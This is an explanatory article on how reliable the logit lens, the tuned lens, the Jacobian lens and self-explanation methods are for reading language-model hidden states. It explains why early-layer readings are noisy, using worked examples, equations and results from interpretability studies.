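# Reliability of the Logit Lens and Self-Explanation Methods in Early Layers and for Complex Concepts

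## What do the logit lens and self-explanation methods read, and what counts as a reliable reading?

The logit lens is a method for reading a language model's internal states as words. It takes the numbers a model has computed partway through its work and runs them through the step that normally produces the model's output, which gives a ranked list of words. Self-explanation methods feed the same numbers to a language model, which describes them in sentences. Researchers use both to look for things a model's output does not reveal, such as the intermediate steps toward an answer. With both methods, readings from early layers are often gibberish, and some concepts are garbled or missing at every depth.

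### From a prompt to a prediction

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use in *PatchLens*, their paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts try out the logit lens. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone.) It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers 1,600 long in the largest version of GPT-2, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes what is already at the position. The layer adds its result to the vector it received:

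$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at one token position after layer $l$, and $f_l$ is everything the layer computes, including what attention brings in from other positions. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. At the last position of the prompt, it starts as little more than the vector for "of". By the final layer it must yield "Rome", so attention must bring in information about the Colosseum somewhere in between.

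To turn the final state $h_L$ into a prediction, the model first applies the final normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), then converts the vector into one score per token, called a logit. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model makes a prediction at every position in the prompt. To write more than one token, it appends the new token to the text and runs again.

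### The logit lens

Every layer's hidden state has the same length, so nothing in the arithmetic prevents a researcher from applying those last operations early:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l))$$

As Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, the final state equals $h_l$ plus the sum of the later layers' updates, and the lens sets that sum to zero. Its output is therefore what the model would predict if every remaining layer contributed nothing. Geometrically, a token's score is the dot product of its row in $W_U$ with the normalized state, so the top-ranked tokens are roughly those whose rows point in the same direction as the state.

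Versions of the formula differ slightly in how they treat normalization. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) omits it, and the original version kept it but left out its learned factors. The learned factors can change the ranking of the tokens, while a pure rescaling can change only how confident the distribution looks.

That original version comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the blogger nostalgebraist, who tried the lens on GPT-2 with a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The readings tended to move from nonsense in the earliest layers to shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses that the remaining layers refined, although some of these phases were sometimes missing. After "an aut", the guess was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and changed to the correct "oregressive" later. After "model with 175", the guess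 changed from "million" to a comma, but the correct word was "billion". The model's final top guess often ranked near the top by the middle of the network.

In one of nostalgebraist's examples, however, the lens ranked the correct next word low until the very last layers. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it, stopping just before the second "plasma", which GPT-2 correctly predicted. The model must have had some record of "plasma" to copy from. Either that record stayed at an earlier position until attention retrieved it, or it was in a form that the lens does not decode. Nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

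### Describing a state in sentences

In the other family of methods, a researcher inserts a hidden state into a prompt and a language model describes it in words. The simplest method copies the state from one run into a placeholder in a second prompt, written to elicit a description, and lets the same model continue the text without further training. Other methods train a model to produce the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to reconstruct the state from that description. A free-text description can express things that no single token can, such as a relation between two people, but it can also be false even when it is fluent.

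People also use "self-explanation" to mean asking a chatbot why it answered as it did, which differs from the methods described here. The chatbot's reply continues the conversation. The model computes it using hidden states, but nobody has selected a state from the earlier run, at a known layer and position, for it to explain. The reply therefore cannot be right or wrong about that state in the way a lens reading can. Whether such replies are honest or accurate is a separate subject.

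### Other tools for reading and changing states

Other techniques, including linear probes and sparse autoencoders, often serve as alternatives to these methods or as checks on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to detect one chosen property in hidden states, such as whether a text is in Spanish. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's hidden states, under the constraint that only a few features can be active at a time.

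The remaining tools alter a hidden state and then run the rest of the model on it. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from the same layer of another run. Steering adds a chosen vector to a state, usually to strengthen a concept. Ablation removes part of a state, for example its component along one direction.

A patching example from Lincroft and colleagues also shows that the logit lens's top-ranked token can differ from the token the model predicts after patching. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens at layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower". Patching that hidden state into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

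### Three claims a reading can make

Suppose a lens returns the word X, or a description mentions it. People then tend to say that the model "is thinking about X", which could mean any of the following:

- The content claim: the state contains X, in the sense that information about X is there to recover.
- The output claim: the model is about to say X, as its next token.
- The use claim: the model uses X, so that changing X in the state would change what the model goes on to do.

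These differ even in simple cases. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a two-step question: the model had to arrive at the planet Mars and then give its color. "Mars" appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Below 58% of the network's depth, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In later layers it returned "Mars" and then "red".

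If "Mars" is at the top of the list at some layer, the content claim is very probably right, since the lens could not have copied the word from the question and noise would be very unlikely to pick it out of the whole vocabulary. The output claim is wrong, because the model outputs "red". A researcher who took the lens literally, as the model's current best prediction of the next token, would have wrongly expected "Mars" as the output, even though the reading was informative.

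The same question also produced the reverse mismatch. The tuned lens, a variant trained to match the model's final output, returned "red" from layer 38 onward. This is correct as a claim about the output, but it doesn't show the middle step. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens was predicting the likely answer from early hints in the state.

The word "Mars" on a list doesn't establish the use claim, because the model might have gone straight from the wording of the question to "red", with "Mars" as a by-product that nothing later depends on. Checking the use claim requires a causal test, which means changing the part of the state that the reading names and checking whether the output changes as the reading predicts. For "Mars", the test would replace the planet's representation with that of a planet of another color.

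Gurnee and colleagues did the equivalent with a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Using directions from their corrected lens, the Jacobian lens, they swapped the state's components for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps made the answer implied by the new middle step the top answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

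Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier, in the median case, than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that swapping "spider" does not change the answer directly through some "8" already in its direction, since the two swaps would then probably take effect at about the same point. Failed swaps are harder to interpret, because a swap can fail either when the model did not use the concept or when the lens's direction for it was only roughly right.

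The use claim can also hold for some tasks and not others. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never named the language. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or detect a switch into another language. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" representation that the lens had found for the "French" one. The model now named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected the language switch. The model uses information about the language to write Spanish, but it doesn't get that information from the part of the state that the lens found. A use claim therefore has to be about a particular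 representation in a particular task, and a causal test on one task does not settle it for another.

Models often represent content that they are not about to output, and there are good reasons to expect this. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, discusses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". According to the reviewer, the model retrieves many facts about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, as soon as it reaches his surname. Nothing in the text up to that point indicates that the sentence will call for a sport, and "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

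The same example shows a weakness in content claims, which matters most for methods that use a second language model to describe the state. If that model learned about Michael Jordan in training, it could output "basketball" from a state that encodes only his name. That output would be true of Jordan but would not accurately describe what the state contains.

Sometimes the logit lens finds the right answer at an intermediate layer, but the model doesn't output it. Curth and colleagues tested models on short family stories in which the model must chain together several relationships to say how two people are related. With ten relationships to chain, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first in up to half of the stories at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model. At the final layer, the correct answer ranked first in 10% of the stories, and the model's top choice was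 often a blank line to fill in. The researchers suspect this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on.

A method can thus be reliable for one claim and not for another. It can fail by returning X when the claim about X is false, or by leaving X out when the claim is true. The logit lens can fail in both ways. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the lens correlational rather than causal, which means it cannot support a use claim by itself.

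*The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, treats logit lens readings as evidence of what can be decoded from a state, not as direct causal evidence. It also limits that analysis to the last ten layers, where the researchers could recognize romanized pieces of words in the output, because the lens can be badly calibrated at earlier layers.

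## Why does the logit lens return noise in early layers?

Because the logit lens treats the later layers' updates as zero, an early reading leaves out most of the model. To see when this matters, call the sum of those updates $\Delta_l$:

$$h_L = h_l + \Delta_l, \qquad \Delta_l = \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} f_k(h_{k-1})$$

Leave normalization aside for the moment, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the rows of $W_U$ for two tokens, a and b. The model's margin between them is

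$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h_L = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h_l + (w_a - w_b)\cdot \Delta_l$$

The first term on the right is the lens's margin, and the other is the later layers' contribution. The lens puts the two tokens in the right order unless the later layers' contribution is in the opposite direction and larger than the lens's margin. Its probabilities are exactly right only if the later layers shift every token's score by the same amount, because a shift that all tokens share doesn't change the softmax output. At the final layer, $\Delta_l$ is zero and the lens is exact. After the first of the 48 layers in the largest GPT-2, $\Delta_l$ includes the contributions of the other 47.

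"Right" here means agreeing with the model's output. A reading can differ from the output and still reflect something in the state, as "Mars" did. But many early readings are unrecognizable. In GPT-2's earliest layers, the lens sometimes returned words like "Garland", which *interpreting GPT* describes as "weird nonsense". The missing updates explain why the lens doesn't return the final answer, but not why it returns "Garland" instead of a plausible intermediate guess.

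### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only three tokens, hidden states with two coordinates, and no normalization. The early state is (0.2, 2). The later layers together rotate any state (x, y) a quarter turn clockwise to (y, −x), so the final state is (2, −0.2).

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Lens score | Lens probability | Final score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
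| dog | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 13% | 2 | 89% |
| the | (0, 1) | 2 | 78% | −0.2 | 10% |
| cat | (−1, 0) | −0.2 | 9% | −2 | 2% |

The lens gives a wrong token high probability, even though the early state already determines the answer, since a quarter turn loses no information. At this layer the vertical coordinate distinguishes dogs from cats, but $W_U$ maps it to a score for "the".

Adding a fixed correction to each token's score would not fix this. For a different early state, (0.2, −2), the lens puts "dog" first with 56%, while the model ends up at "cat" with 89%. The lens gives "dog" and "cat" the same scores as before, 0.2 and −0.2, but the model's answer has changed from "dog" to "cat". A correction has to undo the turn, which is roughly what trained corrections such as the tuned lens are designed to do.

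Nostalgebraist suggested in 2020 that a model could rotate its state at every layer and still compute the same outputs as GPT-2, but the logit lens would return nothing sensible. He gave two reasons why real models mostly keep the same coordinates across layers. First, each layer adds to the state it receives, so leaving a direction unchanged is easier than changing all of them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons only suggest a tendency, which turns out to be weaker in some models than in GPT-2.

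### Concepts change direction between layers

The architecture doesn't require an early layer to store "dog" in the direction that $W_U$ reads. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the residual stream has no built-in basis. A layer is free to store information in any directions that later layers can work with, and $W_U$ constrains only the layers near the output. The resulting mismatch is usually called representational drift, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it as what limits the logit lens.

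The term comes from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the tuned lens. The paper compared the covariance of hidden states across layers, which measures which coordinates vary together and how strongly. The further apart two layers were, the less their covariances resembled each other. The covariance at the final layer, which $W_U$ is trained to decode, often differed sharply even from those of the layers just before it.

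Covariance describes the states as a whole, so it can't show that any particular word's direction has moved. *MicroLens* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing, for 203 words, the word's direction in $W_U$ with the direction that later layers usually turn into that word, as estimated by the Jacobian lens. The two are nearly perpendicular through layer 12 and converge only near the end of the network.

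The same experiments show that the two-dimensional example is too simple. In the example, the later layers rotate every direction, so a researcher who wrote "dog" into the early state as (1, 0) would get (0, −1) at the end, which lowers the logit for "the". In the real model, the added direction reached the output almost unchanged. When the researchers added a different capital city's $W_U$ direction to the state at the last token, that city became the top prediction for 90% of 79 items from layer 7 onward.

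But when they used $W_U$ directions to swap one entity for another in two fact-lookup tasks, the model gave the new entity's answer in only 2% of pairs in one task and 16% in the other. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded in 73% and 45% at the same layers. So a word seems to have at least two directions in the same state. Strengthening one makes the model output the word, while later layers use the other to work out facts about it. The logit lens reads the output direction, and early-layer states may have only a small component along it.

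Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write down what the lens discards. Add a small vector $v$ to the state at layer $l$. To a first approximation, the final state changes by

$$\left[\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(I+J_M^k\right)\left(I+J_A^k\right)\right] v$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ describe how the outputs of layer $k$'s attention and multilayer perceptron respond to small changes in their inputs. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route that $v$ can take through the remaining layers. The logit lens keeps only the term $Iv$, the route that bypasses every later component. At layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B, a 26-layer Google model, there are at least $2^{36}$ terms, or about 69 billion. Most of them may be tiny, so we can't tell from their number how much they matter.

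Lee and colleagues also measured how much the result of this product depends on the surrounding text. They took directions from sparse autoencoders and carried each one to the output in many contexts. Variation between contexts made up 20% of the effect's average squared size at layer 22 of Gemma-3-1B and 89% at layer 7. Real drift therefore varies with context, unlike the fixed turn per layer in the example. By this measure, a correction that uses the same matrix for every prompt can capture only about 11% of the effect at layer 7.

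### Early features that the lens cannot label

Researchers often use the lens to label sparse autoencoder features, since multiplying a feature's direction by $W_U$ gives the tokens it should promote. Lee and colleagues show that for one layer-1 feature, this produced "anwhile", "aping", "unle", "theless" and "pie". Their method, Query Lens, also includes the indirect routes, and it produced "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film" for the same feature.

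A sensible list could still be wrong about the feature, so they checked the lists against the model's behavior. They strengthened each feature while the model continued 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens whose rank rose most. They then counted how many of these appeared among the 25 tokens each method had listed.

| Layer of Gemma-3-1B | Found by the logit lens | Found by Query Lens |
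|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 15.6% |

At layer 7, the logit lens found one promoted token for every four features. Query Lens found about one per feature, which is much better but still misses about 24 of each feature's 25 promoted tokens. Near the output, the logit lens does better than Query Lens. The direct route accounts for most of the effect there, and Lee and colleagues think the context-dependent terms add more variance than information.

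GPT-5-nano rated the logit lens's output lists as less coherent than Query Lens's. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how clearly each list of 25 tokens centered on one theme, the logit lens averaged between 4.1 and 5.1 on the four models tested, compared with 5.3 to 7.0 for Query Lens. These averages cover all the layers sampled, not just the early ones.

### The final normalization meets states it never sees in the model

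The logit lens applies the model's final normalization to early states, though the model itself applies it only to final states. Early states can differ from final ones in overall size, which does little harm because scaling every coordinate equally leaves the token ranking unchanged. They can also differ in the relative sizes of their coordinates, which causes problems when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

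If the early state in the example has a third coordinate, making it (0.2, 2, 100), its root mean square is about 58. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, divides each coordinate by this value, which shrinks the first two to 0.003 and 0.035. If every row of $W_U$ has a zero in the third place, the three tokens keep their order but each gets about a third of the probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes early readings as typically diffuse, and this shrinkage can produce such readings. If the row for "cat" instead has a small entry in the third place, say 0.1, "cat" gets a score of 0.17 and ranks first, even though that entry has nothing to do with cats at this layer.

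Massive activations are such coordinates. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats a common definition, under which the largest value in the hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. These values appear in the first layers, stay roughly constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last layers. The final normalization and $W_U$ are therefore trained on states in which they have largely disappeared, but the lens applies both to middle-layer states that contain them at full size. Massive activations occur only at certain tokens, such as punctuation marks, so they can ruin a reading at one position without affecting the next.

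Coordinate values vary greatly in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, while values in Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model rose gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the last layers. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variation between states, whereas it took hundreds of directions in models without them. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia 12B, a research model from EleutherAI, where two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the covariance from there on. The gradual drift was still visible after the researchers removed those two dimensions, so large coordinates and drift are separate problems.

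The model itself can tolerate these values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that in most current architectures each layer normalizes its input before using it, so one coordinate can grow very large without changing the next layer's computation much. Each of these normalizations has its own learned factors, which can scale down a coordinate that is always huge at that depth. The lens instead uses the factors of the final normalization, which are fitted to a different set of states.

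### Too many common words, or too few

In GPT-2, the final normalization also adds a learned constant vector $b$. Multiplying $b$ by $W_U$ gives a fixed amount that is added to each token's score, whatever the layer or prompt. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that this constant makes common words more probable and rare words less probable in GPT-2 and BERT. If an early state contributes little useful information to the ranking, the constant would probably dominate and fill the list with words like "the".

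Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found the opposite when they sorted the lens's top-ranked tokens by how often each occurs in Wikipedia. In early layers, most of these tokens fell outside the thousand most common. In Pythia-6.9B, the lens also gave common tokens far less probability than the model's final layer did. When they used the tuned lens on the same states, common tokens dominated, so the shortage of common tokens came from the plain lens. They attribute this to the lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers being close to arbitrary, since an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands will almost always be rare.

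Another finding suggests why the final constant doesn't prevent this. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined eight models and found that each had between 4 and 38 dimensions in its last layer that take extreme values on most inputs. Pythia-12B had 36, and for the common words they favor, they contributed about as much to the score as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. When all dimensions except these 36 were set to zero, the model produced only 195 distinct tokens across 50,000 passages, and it produced "the" 15,272 times.

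Most of these dimensions are not extreme in earlier layers. An early state would then lack much of what makes common words likely in the final state, and the lens would underrate those words. This is an inference, because Macocco and colleagues did not test the lens. Three of their eight models (OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and Stable-12B) also did not clearly show the pattern. But the inference fits what Gupta and colleagues saw in a Pythia model. Whether the lens lists too many or too few common words for an early layer probably depends on how much of those words' probability comes from the model's last layers and how much from its constants.

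Either way, the error is systematic. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over many positions and did the same for the model's output. If the lens made only random errors, the two averages would be about equal, but in GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the averages for Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different ability, differ by 0.0068 bits.

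The logit lens may return noise in early layers partly because it treats $\Delta_l$ as zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the model can rely on it as a constant, but the lens leaves it out. In plots of a word's probability across layers, a steady rise may therefore look like accumulating evidence for the word when it partly reflects a bias that fades with depth.

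### Why some models echo the prompt

The first few readings also depend on whether the model uses the same matrix for $W_U$ and for its input embeddings, which supply each token's starting vector. Some models do, which researchers call tying. In a tied model, applying the lens to the starting vector compares the input token's row with every row of the same matrix. The best match is usually the input token itself, so the lens repeats the prompt.

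In an untied model, the logit lens's first reading need not have any relation to the token the model has just received. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's input and output vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.012, so they were almost perpendicular. Even after the best linear map from one set of vectors to the other was applied, the average similarity was only 0.574.

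How long the lens echoes the input token varies by model. In GPT-2, which ties its embeddings, nostalgebraist found that after a single layer the reading looked more like the final output than the input. Some trace of the input token remained, usually at a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" in the repeated-phrase example kept an unusually high rank. In BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and in Meta's small OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. A prompt word that appears at layer 5 may therefore be left over from its starting vector rather than something the model has computed.

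Tying the input embedding to $W_U$ may not help the lens, even though the state then begins in the coordinates that $W_U$ uses. Lopardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on a tied and an untied OLMo-1B and measured how far each reading was from the model's final output. At the input layer, the gap was 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one, probably because the output side of the network dominates early training, so the shared matrix becomes a good output matrix and a poor source of starting vectors. The two models also trained on different versions of the same dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

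The models that still tie their embedding and unembedding matrices are mostly smaller or older. Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models from 8B upward all use separate matrices.

### GPT-2 is an unusually easy case

The logit lens became known through its results on GPT-2, which still shape what people expect of it, but its early readings are poor even on that model. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) ran the lens over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text with GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0 to 11. The lens's top token was correct 0.7% of the time on the starting vectors, 3.0% after layer 0, 8.6% after layer 5, 22.7% after layer 8 and 39.0% after layer 11. After layer 11, the lens gives the model's own prediction, so "correct" must mean matching the next token in the text, and 39.0% is the most any layer could be expected to reach.

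The lens can score low on an early layer because it misreads the state, because the state doesn't yet hold a good prediction, or both. A tuned lens was right 9.0% of the time after layer 0, so misreading accounts for at least 6 of the 36 points that separate layer 0 from the final layer. The rest could come from misreading that the tuned lens doesn't correct, or from computation the model hasn't done yet. The lens probably scored only 0.7% on the starting vectors because it echoes the input word, and words seldom follow themselves.

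The logit lens works less well on other model families. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM, OPT-125M or GPT-Neo through much of their depth. Nostalgebraist had already tried to improve the method for GPT-Neo by running the hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it. When tested on GPT-Neo-2.7B with a passage about transformers, this version still returned nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32.

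Lee and colleagues' measurements, made to check their tuned lenses, allow a comparison with newer models. They used the KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the model's final distribution. This divergence is zero when the two agree and grows quickly when the lens gives little probability to the tokens the model favors.

| Model | Layers | KL divergence, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
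| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 4.96 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 28 | 6.29 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 36 | 8.62 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 10.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16.78 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 18 | 19.29 |

Size doesn't explain the order, because the smallest Gemma is the worst. Tied embeddings don't explain it either, since all six models have them. The averages include late layers, where the lens does well, so they can't show how badly it does in the early layers alone.

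Another comparison also suggests that the plain lens suits GPT-2. In the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the plain lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. If early states in GPT-2 already lie close to the output coordinates, a correction for drift has little to fix and can add errors.

### A method that relied on early readings

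DoLa, a 2024 technique for making a model's answers more factual, builds on early-layer readings from one family of models. At each step it applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. It then scores each plausible token by $\log(q_L/q_P)$, where $q_L$ is the token's final probability and $q_P$ its probability at the chosen layer. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token that gains a lot of probability late is more likely to be true.

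For two candidate answers a and b, the difference between their scores is

$$\log\frac{q_L(a)}{q_L(b)} - \log\frac{q_P(a)}{q_P(b)}$$

The first term is the model's ordinary preference. DoLa adds only the other term, so the early reading has to distinguish a from b in a useful way. If the early reading gives both the same probability, DoLa changes nothing, and if it is noise, DoLa adds that noise to the answer.

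The original tests covered only the first generation of Llama models. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested ten models from seven families and reported the best setting they found for each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of questions on which the model ranked the single correct answer first rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It didn't change for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B or either Llama 3 model. It fell from 39% to 37% for Qwen 2 7B, from 37% to 34% for Llama 2 70B and from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model ranks the true continuation of a news text first, Llama 7B gained five points, Pythia lost three, and no other model's score changed by more than one point.

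The researchers plotted the lens's probabilities for correct and incorrect answers at every layer. Both stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer, so the early readings gave little indication of which answer was true. They attribute this to the mistaken assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually with depth. But the plots would look the same if early states did favor the true answer in directions that $W_U$ cannot decode, and an experiment that uses only the plain lens can't distinguish these explanations.

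## Can a corrected lens read early layers?

Researchers mainly use two corrections to the logit lens. The tuned lens learns a map from each layer's hidden states to the model's output. The Jacobian lens computes how, on average, a change in a layer's state would affect the final states. Both can give readable results at depths where the logit lens returns noise. The Jacobian lens is better at picking up intermediate concepts, while the tuned lens mostly predicts the output. In Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither was much use in roughly the first third of the model.

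### How the tuned lens learns its correction

Belrose and colleagues started from the logit lens and changed two things. They first replaced the zero that it uses for the later layers' updates with a learned constant vector $b_l$, which can stand in for whatever those layers add on average. They then added a matrix $A_l$ to convert the state from layer $l$'s coordinates to those of the final layer:

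$$\text{tuned}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

In the two-dimensional example, where the later layers turn every state (x, y) into (y, −x), the ideal $b_l$ is zero and the ideal matrix is the quarter turn itself:

$$A_l = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

It maps the early state (0.2, 2) to (2, −0.2), and the lens then gives "dog" 89%, as the model does.

To train the lens, Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and adjusted $A_l$ and $b_l$ separately for each layer, so as to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's:

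$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{tuned}(h_l)\big)\right]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the next word in the text, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model doesn't know. Each matrix started as the identity, so the lens began as a plain logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

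The resulting lens predicted text better than the logit lens across the models Belrose and colleagues tested, and its average probabilities were much closer to the model's. A lens trained for one layer also worked on nearby layers with little loss. The loss grew as the two layers' covariances became less alike (a correlation of −0.78), as expected if the lens corrects for drift. They also removed the directions in the model's states that most influenced the lens, and found that these tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too.

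The lens is trained to predict the model's output, so its training doesn't reward showing anything else. This would explain why it returned "red" but not "Mars" on the question about the planet's color. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives similar cases. The tuned lens returned the next letter at one position in a protein sequence, and whitespace at the end of a line of poetry. In both cases, the Jacobian lens showed what the model had computed about the protein or the rhyme. These intermediate concepts sometimes appeared in the tuned lens's list too, but lower down.

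### Do early tuned-lens readings come from the state?

In early layers, the tuned lens mostly returns very common words. Gupta and colleagues applied it to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using the lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top-ranked tokens changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues concluded that early predictions are statistical guesses, such as "the", which models then refine using context.

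For that to be true, the guess has to be in the state. But the lens has parameters of its own, and these could produce the same words. Suppose a lens ignored the state and returned one fixed distribution $q$ for every input. Its training loss would split into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\right] + D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the model's output averaged over all positions. Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \bar p$. So a lens that can extract nothing from the state learns to return the average output, in which words like "the" rank highest.

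Gupta and colleagues recognized that the tuned lens might be biased and ran two checks. In one, they compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average at the final layer of Pythia-6.9B. The averages matched, which they take to show that the tuned lens doesn't inflate common words. However, a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the average final-layer distribution, $\bar p$, would also pass this check.

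In the other check, they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. "The" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in Pythia's early layers, while tokens that are actually that rare seldom ranked first. This is better evidence because, under the altered loss, the best fixed distribution would give "the" about a thousandth of its usual weight relative to other words.

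It still doesn't settle the question, because $b_l$ is a single vector and can't easily set each token's score independently. Common words share directions in the final state, such as the outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found. So a shift that raises "of" and "a" may also raise "the", even when that barely lowers the loss.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that a flaw in the training loss would affect every layer, whereas common words dominate the lens's output only in early layers. But the same pattern would appear if the early readings were uninformative, because a lens gives the average output only where it can extract little other information.

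Gurnee and colleagues examined the tuned lens's matrix $A_l$ and bias term $b_l$ separately. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's direction for a token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's direction for the same token, so $A_l$ changed the direction very little. When they removed $b_l$, the two lenses' readings became nearly identical. They conclude that the tuned lens's advantage in these layers comes from the bias term alone, "which means it is ignoring the input".

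The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. If $A_l$ is the identity, the lens computes $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l + b_l))$, so its output can still vary with the state $h_l$ even though the correction is the same for every input. Gupta and colleagues saw several top tokens in Pythia, whereas a fixed output would have had only one. The 9.0% accuracy that Balogh measured for the tuned lens after the first layer of GPT-2 Small also counts against a fixed output. A lens that always gave the same answer would probably have scored about half as much, since "the" makes up 4% to 5% of Wikipedia tokens.

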